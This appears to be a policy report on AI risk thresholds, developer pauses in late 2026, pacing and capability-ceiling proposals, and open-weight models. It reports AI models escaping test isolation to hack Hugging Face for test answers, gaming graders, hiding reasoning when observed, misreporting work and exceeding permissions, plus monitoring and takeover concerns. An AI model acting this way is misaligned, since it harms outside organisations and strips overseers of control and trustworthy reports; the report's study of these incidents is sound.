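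The risk limits in older industries are less scientific than they look. Koessler and colleagues report that the accepted yearly likelihood of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied an existing figure, and few calculated one by comparing costs and benefits. A numerical limit is useful mainly because a company has to state it before knowing which product it will block.

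### Why developers measure capability instead

Governments and companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 that AI needed limits. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company could decide what "intolerable" meant and define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment setting. Twelve companies later published safety frameworks in response, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

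Developers generally chose capability thresholds. An invented example shows how these differ from risk thresholds. Suppose that 200 criminal groups a year try to break into hospital networks, each with a 1% chance of success, and that a successful attack causes $20 million of damage. The expected damage is

200 × 0.01 × $20 million = $40 million a year

A new model raises each group's chance to 1.5% and the expected damage to $60 million, an increase of $20 million. A filter that removes nine-tenths of the extra help would reduce that increase to $2 million. If the risk threshold is $5 million of added damage a year, the developer may release the model only with the filter.

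Under a capability threshold, a developer whose model can help with break-ins would have to add the prescribed safeguards, but would not have to estimate at release how much damage the model might do.

The estimate depends heavily on how many criminal groups try. If 2,000 do, the filtered model adds $20 million and fails, but if only 40 do, even the unfiltered model passes, adding $4 million. The developer has no good way to count these groups. Governments may have intelligence about them, but they know less about the models.

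Multiplying likelihood by damage can also hide the size of a possible disaster. A 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 billion and a 1 in 1 million chance of losing $10 trillion both have an expected loss of $10 million, but only the second could ruin a large country. Regulators therefore often set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many.

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless want companies to define risk thresholds. A capability is only a proxy for danger, so a company that looks only at capabilities may spend heavily on a minor risk and neglect a larger one. It could compare risks by expressing them in the same units, such as expected deaths. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company with a model ready to sell to accept whatever risk the model poses.

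They recommend using the risk threshold mainly to choose capability thresholds:

1. Decide how much risk of a given harm is acceptable.
2. Trace the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards.
4. Make that level the capability threshold, and choose safeguards that should bring the risk back below the limit.

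The developer then tests for the capability before each release. It can also estimate the risk directly, but Koessler and colleagues would treat that estimate as one consideration among several until such estimates become more reliable. A developer that exceeds the risk threshold might, for instance, have to notify its board or a regulator, or do more testing.

One objection to risk thresholds is that companies would produce lower estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that no single assessor determines the overall estimate. For example, one person might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen, and another how much it helps with growing it. This makes manipulation harder, though the company still chooses the assessors unless a regulator intervenes. A bigger weakness is that Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that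 seems too loose if the capability is very useful, which would open the risk threshold to the same bargaining it was meant to prevent.

### What experts want from a threshold

In September and October 2024, researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts what these limits should look like. They invited 379 people, most of them members of the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

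| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or numerical ranges | 0.62 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as no deployment | 0.00 |
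| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts wanted a limit on unacceptable risk but would not commit to following it strictly. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) attribute this mainly to unreliable risk estimates. The experts were more willing to stop work because of a model's capabilities. They supported pausing development and deployment when a company crossed a capability threshold without adequate safeguards (0.83), and supported a pause more strongly when a model had an ability that no safeguard could make acceptable (1.27).

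Respondents from companies were less keen on outside involvement. On average, they rated the idea that a company should tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold at 0.5, against 1.33 for other respondents. This gap may depend on very few people, since the published averages are consistent with 12 company respondents and 33 others. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so their results provide little evidence of how many experts would prefer another approach.

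### Five small increases

Even an agreed limit can fail if each developer counts only the marginal risk its own model adds. Suppose the existing risk of some catastrophe is 100 units, and five companies in turn release models that each add 10% to the risk at the time.

| Release | Risk before | Added | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Second | 110 | 11 | 121 |
| Third | 121 | 12.1 | 133.1 |
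| Fourth | 133.1 | 13.3 | 146.4 |
| Fifth | 146.4 | 14.6 | 161.1 |

If five successive releases each raise risk by 10%, the total rises by about 61%, because 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. If the rule allows each model to add up to 15% to the current risk, every release passes. If it instead caps the total at 25% above the original level, the third release fails, even though the developers behave identically, because the baseline no longer rises with each release.

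The increases do not always compound like this. If the fifth model gives attackers only what they could already get from the fourth, it adds almost no risk, and its developer can fairly say so. The increases compound when each model is slightly more capable, easier to obtain or worse protected than the last.

A developer in fifth place has a reasonable defence for releasing its model. If it refuses, the total risk stays at 146 and does not fall to 100. If a rival soon releases something equivalent, the total reaches 161 anyway, so refusing only delays the increase. Refusing could even raise the risk if customers turn to a model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's policy accommodated this argument by allowing the company to proceed based on what its competitors were doing.

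But all five developers can use this defence, even the first, if it expects the other four to follow. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally near a red line, some of them citing competitors. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

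The defence is therefore a good argument against relying on one company to refuse, but it does little to justify letting total risk rise. A common limit would make the defence much weaker, because a company that stopped at the limit would know that its rivals had to stop too. The limit would need a fixed baseline. The three American state laws partly provide one, because they do not let a developer discount the risk from information merely because another general-purpose model already provides it, but they do not cap total risk.

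### People who bear the risk

Unlike the father in d'Alembert's argument, who could refuse a risk that made sense for a king, people exposed to an epidemic or an attack on a power grid cannot individually refuse the risk a developer takes, and they often do not know what that risk is.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued that companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough". Makers of food and medicines have an interest in selling their products, so independent institutions decide how much risk is tolerable. Newman and colleagues found it "chilling" that Google alone had defined its threshold, judged whether a model had crossed it and decided what to do. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026, but *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside commentary, finds that the framework still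 relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Developers can reply that they set limits because nobody else had done so, and because the Seoul commitments called for it. They also know most about their models, and a government that fixed detailed limits too early might choose the wrong ones. These are good reasons for developers to have acted first, but they do not give a company the right to the final decision, because knowing how dangerous a model is does not settle how much danger other people should accept.

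The benefits also matter. A patient waiting for a new drug may want a looser limit than a neighbour who fears an epidemic. A public body could at least consider both, whereas a developer's revenue reflects what its customers will pay, not the interests of most people exposed to the danger.

Regulators have mostly divided the work of setting risk limits with developers. In the EU, developers write their own criteria and the AI Office examines them, while the American states rely more on publication. This lets companies improve their safeguards without waiting for a new law, but officials need enough expertise to challenge a company's estimate. Few governments seem ready to do that. The World Internet Conference programme assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

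A limit set by the state is not automatically legitimate either. Public authorities set China's pass marks, but chatbot users have no obvious say in which political answers count as dangerous. The US government keeps its threshold for hacking ability secret, so the public cannot object to it. British nuclear limits have a stronger claim to legitimacy, because they are public and a government answerable to voters can change them. People who live near a nuclear power station have not personally agreed to the risk, but they can find out the limit and campaign for a lower one.

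The experts in the 2024 survey preferred panels that included governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected. They rated input from the general public lower, at 0.66, and some doubted that the public had enough technical knowledge. Such doubts are a much stronger reason to let specialists estimate the risk than to let them decide how much is acceptable. American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they drew up their safety goals in the early 1980s.

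Consultation within one country would still leave out most of the people at risk. The American nuclear limits apply to people within one mile or 50 miles of a plant, while a pathogen designed with an AI model could spread anywhere. People in Peru have no vote on rules made in Washington, Brussels or Beijing, and the companies that promised in Seoul to define intolerable risk did not have to consult them.

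## Companies holding models back in autumn 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly stopped work on new models, although no regulator had ordered them to. OpenAI halted training twice and cancelled a release. Anthropic postponed a training run and paused the general release of new frontier models. Each stop came with a condition for resuming, and the company itself judged whether it had met that condition.

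### The Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual safeguards. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face that held the answers to the test, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

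Other companies soon found similar cases, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a breach in August, and Google admitted in September that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May.

The safeguards around public products, such as classifiers, identity checks and account bans, could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because they control customers and no customer was involved. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer the breach was like a new aircraft crashing during a test flight onto people who weren't even passengers. Companies also use unreleased models to write the code that trains and monitors later models, so a badly flawed model could cause flaws in its successors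 before anyone outside the company had seen any of them.

### OpenAI's two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI's first pause followed from its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. According to the definition quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls.

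OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). At the same time, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it watched. If an alert suggested that a model had crossed an important security boundary, staff were supposed to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

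OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on the day of the first announcement that the company was working to make Astra generally available and did not want to reserve powerful models for "a chosen few", as Fiegerman (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*. OpenAI released the model about a month after the pause, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. By then, OpenAI had firmly classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the highest threshold in its framework. That classification required stronger safeguards but did not block the release.

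It is doubtful whether those safeguards were enough. The researchers who ran the safety tests found that about half the time Astra could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading. They told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026).

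The second pause involved a different model, a research model still in training. On 20 September, it exploited a fault in the network's address system and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had designed its environment to be offline. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI therefore seems to have broken the 30-minute rule it had announced a month earlier. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a research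 model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in alignment tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission and tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and called the bar "extremely high", but did not define it. Jain said that developers want a model to keep going when a task gets difficult, which GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models, but that a persistent model is also more likely to exceed its instructions.

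OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and on 18 November it explained its safety procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it goes to customers. The reviewers judge the model together with its safeguards. During training, when nobody knows much about a model's alignment, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models with no live internet access and uses its strongest models to look for ways to escape that isolation. Alignment counts for more once employees and then customers give the model wider access.

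| Model | What OpenAI did | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Paused some work in August, released it in early September | Safeguards required for Critical hacking ability | OpenAI judged them sufficient |
| Research model, 20 September | Stopped training and evaluation for 11 days | No access to the internet during training | Failed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled the October release | Alignment tests on honesty and staying within authorisation | Failed |
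| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released it in November | Safety review of the model and its safeguards | Presumably passed |

GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to a prohibition, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over the model's conduct. But OpenAI objected to how the model used its abilities, not to the abilities themselves. The loss was also modest. OpenAI had added two other models to the GPT-6 line the week before, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. This was correction in Foucault's sense, except that the company itself set the norm, examined the model and decided when the successor was good enough.

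Companies can also change the limits behind these decisions. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The changes reported so far made the rules stricter. But since 2025 OpenAI has also stated in the framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

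### Amodei's case for slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved towards controls on development during the year. In a June essay, he compared models to aircraft and said the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any model that failed mandatory tests, as Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a letter about the automation of AI research, a stage that comes before release. They asked the US government to help develop tools that could slow such research across the industry if necessary. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

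In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for pacing frontier AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face breach, in which AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei accepted that the damage was minimal, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over huge numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

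Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so researchers would have learned little about the dangers from studying them. By 2026 researchers could learn a lot from models about what goes wrong, and he thought even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic soon did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, those governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, not halting training. Outsiders would confirm that the company had taken that time.

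*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, turned this into an outline for legislation:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators would check safety practices from inside each company.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.
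5. The government could block the training or deployment of models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei also said Anthropic was already delaying its next training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if safety work was not far enough along. Anthropic had also put off the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The company would keep general releases of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work could begin at once.

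Only the hold on general releases steers deployment in the way that was done with Claude Opus 4 or Fable 5. It controls who gets a finished model, and it depends on the quality of the filters. The other measures apply before any customer is involved. They have to apply that early because a company that only postpones a release can keep using the model to build the next one. The public would then see a slowdown while research continued to accelerate.

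### What a waiting period slows

Amodei compared the proposed wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Some arithmetic helps to explain the comparison. Suppose that research goes *g* times as fast with the newest model as with the previous one. During a wait of *W* days, researchers keep working with the older model and get through only *W*/*g* days' worth of what they could have done with the new one. The wait therefore costs them

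W × (1 − 1/g) days

| Speed of research with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8.2 days |
| 1.5 times as fast | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 5 times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The speeds are invented, but the pattern holds for any figures. A wait slows progress only a little while each new model helps slightly with research, and much more if models begin to transform it. If AI could do all the research itself, with each model building the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six successive models a year, a 90-day wait four, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. Waiting 14 days would do very little to slow development in the situation that worries Amodei most, although he says the company may lengthen the wait.

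A 60-day waiting period slows development but does not limit how capable a model may become. When it ends, the company can use the model for anything, and its successor may be a small or an enormous improvement. The wait gives people time to study each model before it influences the next, and its value depends on whether they find the problems in that time and can act on them.

The fifth principle differs because an agency that can forbid a training run until safety improves is enforcing a conditional prohibition, much like the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February. The new prohibition would bind every developer under American law, so Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise would no longer apply, at least to American rivals. An agency that kept extending the wait under the fourth principle could also turn a speed limit into a ban on using a particular model for research.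 The scheme's strictness would depend on thresholds that the outline leaves to legislators.

A legislator would also have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Work that makes a model more reliable may help safety and sales equally, as OpenAI's trouble with persistence suggests. If the wait starts when training ends, the rule would also have to cover unfinished versions, or a company could use them early. Anthropic currently decides these questions for itself.

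### Altman and Brockman's movable ceiling

Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable AI becomes instead of how fast it advances. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

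The two proposals address different dangers. Amodei's speed limit assumes that safety research can catch up if it has time. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, slowing down is not enough, because slow progress will eventually produce the same gap. But a ceiling alone would let companies race towards it as fast as they liked.

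But Altman wrote, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety grows and people become more capable. The proposal therefore looks like Foucault's bandwidth, with an edge that is reset as the evidence changes, but it does not specify who would reset it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal gives governments no specific role, does not set the first limit, and includes no verification or penalty. Amodei's outline leaves such decisions to the law, while Altman and Brockman rely on standards that the companies share.

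They would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the actual next token a probability *p* at each of *N* positions, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. The measure takes little compute and is hard to saturate, but companies cannot easily compare their results because perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole text, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of 4, although neither predicts the text better.

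Perplexity also misses gains from letting a model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged both problems. A model could therefore become much more dangerous while staying within the permitted limit. Altman and Brockman want other evaluations alongside perplexity, and regulation would probably have to rely mainly on those.

OpenAI has begun publishing its perplexity figures despite their commercial value. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure, which either proposal would need. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred "pacing" to "pause".

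### What a six-week delay buys

Amodei called the delay substantial, given how close the leading American companies are to one another. But one company's delay doesn't stop its rivals. Researchers can also use what they learn in the meantime in the training run that starts in January, which may make up some of the lost time. If OpenAI and Google had also delayed their runs, the six weeks would have mattered much more.

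The work done during the delay is a better argument for it than the postponement itself. Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are due to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company could have done this work without a delay, but engineers who are busy launching a training run are not available to fix the company's security.

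Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more suspicious, because nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The company had also already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, saying it was postponing a training run by more than a month to protect the model's weights. Meanwhile it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its stock-market listing. The prospectus is the best public evidence that the delay was real, though, because a false statement in it carries legal risk. METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to confirm the dates. But the company kept selling its newest products throughout, so the delay does not yet show that it would hold to a limit at a serious cost.

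### Objections from governments, competitors and campaigners

President Trump refused to slow down. He called the idea that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He has also argued that strict rules would let China catch up. His administration has been more willing to accept inspection. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

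The argument about China has some merit. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months. At the highest invented speed in the table, three successive 90-day waits would reduce that lead by about seven months, enough to eliminate it if it is at the lower end of his range. He proposes preserving the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights and research secrets.

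This answer complicates his third step. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and keep the country out of global AI governance. Even if the export controls are wise, Chinese officials would understandably hesitate to join a slowdown proposed by someone who wants China to stay behind. Amodei's position is consistent only if China has its own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI, which it may well have.

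Competition law may hinder coordination at home too. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Rivals who agree to delay better products could also be protecting their profits at customers' expense. Anthropic's six-week delay is fairly safe from this objection because the company made the decision without consulting anyone. The shared standards that Amodei and Altman both want are more open to it. A statute that imposed the same wait on every company would largely avoid the problem.

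Some people in the industry see such a statute as self-serving. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that rules aimed at companies with armies of lawyers let incumbents write the rules and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Le Pogam also complained that Amodei said much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. The June order against Fable 5 makes the second complaint hard to dismiss. The first applies better to testing and audits, whose fixed costs are harder for a newcomer to bear, than to the wait, which burdens the leader most because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, whereas an incumbent looking for protection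 would normally ask for the opposite.

Other critics think he asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar responded by calling for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted in November that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, and wanted a pause until alignment and security were much better, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. On that timetable, a law that Congress has not begun to draft would probably come too late.

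Mowshowitz supports the five principles but doubts they would have much effect. A developer could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports with one that reveals very little, and a test changes nothing unless somebody can act on a bad result. He also questions Amodei's promise, in the second essay, that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. That would be a true prohibition, with no allowance for competitors or lost revenue. But Amodei does not explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

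## Open-weight models, which cannot be adjusted after release

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (weights) of an open-weight model. When Anthropic or OpenAI delays a model, people can still use the open-weight models that are already out. Most of the best ones come from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek. Steering deployment depends on someone being able to change the terms of use after release, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

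### After the download

The safeguards on a hosted model work because every request goes through the company's servers. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model on their own machines, out of the company's reach:

1. The developer never receives the request, so there is no central log and nobody can count how often people misuse the model.
2. The user has no account for the developer to check or close.
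3. The classifier is a separate program, and the user can simply leave it out.
4. The model's habit of refusing is stored in the weights, and the user can remove it with further training.
5. If the developer later finds a serious fault, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Other people will have copied the old one.

In June 2026 the US government cut off every user's access to Fable 5 within hours. It could not have cut off access to a model stored on thousands of private computers.

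Some open models hardly need tampering before they accept potentially dangerous requests. The French nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and found that it refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Hardware still limits who can run the best open-weight models. The files for Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up uses 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Most people therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which could keep logs and run filters. But an attacker can look for a host that does neither, or rent the chips. The protection is also temporary. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer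 graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

### How far behind open models are

The lack of controls on open models matters less for frontier risks the further those models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap with an index that combines scores on general tests. For each open model, he looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights were released on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score. No open model had beaten Kimi by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

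Open models lag further behind in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

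Other estimates vary with what they measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute had found a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a narrower range from its tests. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaged general ability over the first months of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models did relatively worse on tests with secret questions, probably in part because developers can train, deliberately or not, on public ones.

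| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, two recent open models | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

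All of these understate the distance to the best models, because companies have stronger ones that they have not released. But they may overstate the practical difference for an attacker, who needs a model that is good enough and cheap. When the testing company Vals tested models on breaking into simulated corporate networks, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. An attempt cost two or three dollars with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's. OpenAI's lead was larger in the harder of the two scenarios, where the models had to get from one company's network into another's. Its model achieved 27 of the 31 objectives there, and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

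### What a head start buys

By restricting a closed model, a company can protect the world at most until an open model matches it. Anthropic began restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers GLM-5.3 the open model that reached the same class of ability, though it scores slightly lower on Epoch AI's index. Its weights were public by about early September, so the restriction provided roughly five months of protection.

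Defenders used some of that time well. A study summarized by Mediafax examined 13 large American companies that had early access to Mythos. Their disclosures of security flaws rose by about 120% relative to those of Chinese technology companies, which had no access, but by only about 40% relative to those of 26 large companies from outside China. On a base of 29 flaws per company a month, 40% is about 12 more, or roughly 750 across the 13 companies over five months. The extra disclosures help only people who install the repairs. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that an open model can work backwards from a published repair to an attack on users who have not yet received it.

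The next head start may matter more. In tests reported in December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The network had strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or escape the notice of a good security team. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, so if open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, one will be able to break into the same network in about March or April 2027.

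### Attackers with cheap models

Lambert argued earlier in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence of great harm. After a wave of critical software flaws and reported hacks in October, he mostly kept his view but became nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" understated a difficult and expensive period of repair.

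The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on defending their systems, has better evidence about actual attacks. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, reports a marked rise since September in attacks by AI agents. The attackers combined programs designed for testing a company's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the channel through which software uses a hosted model.) The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

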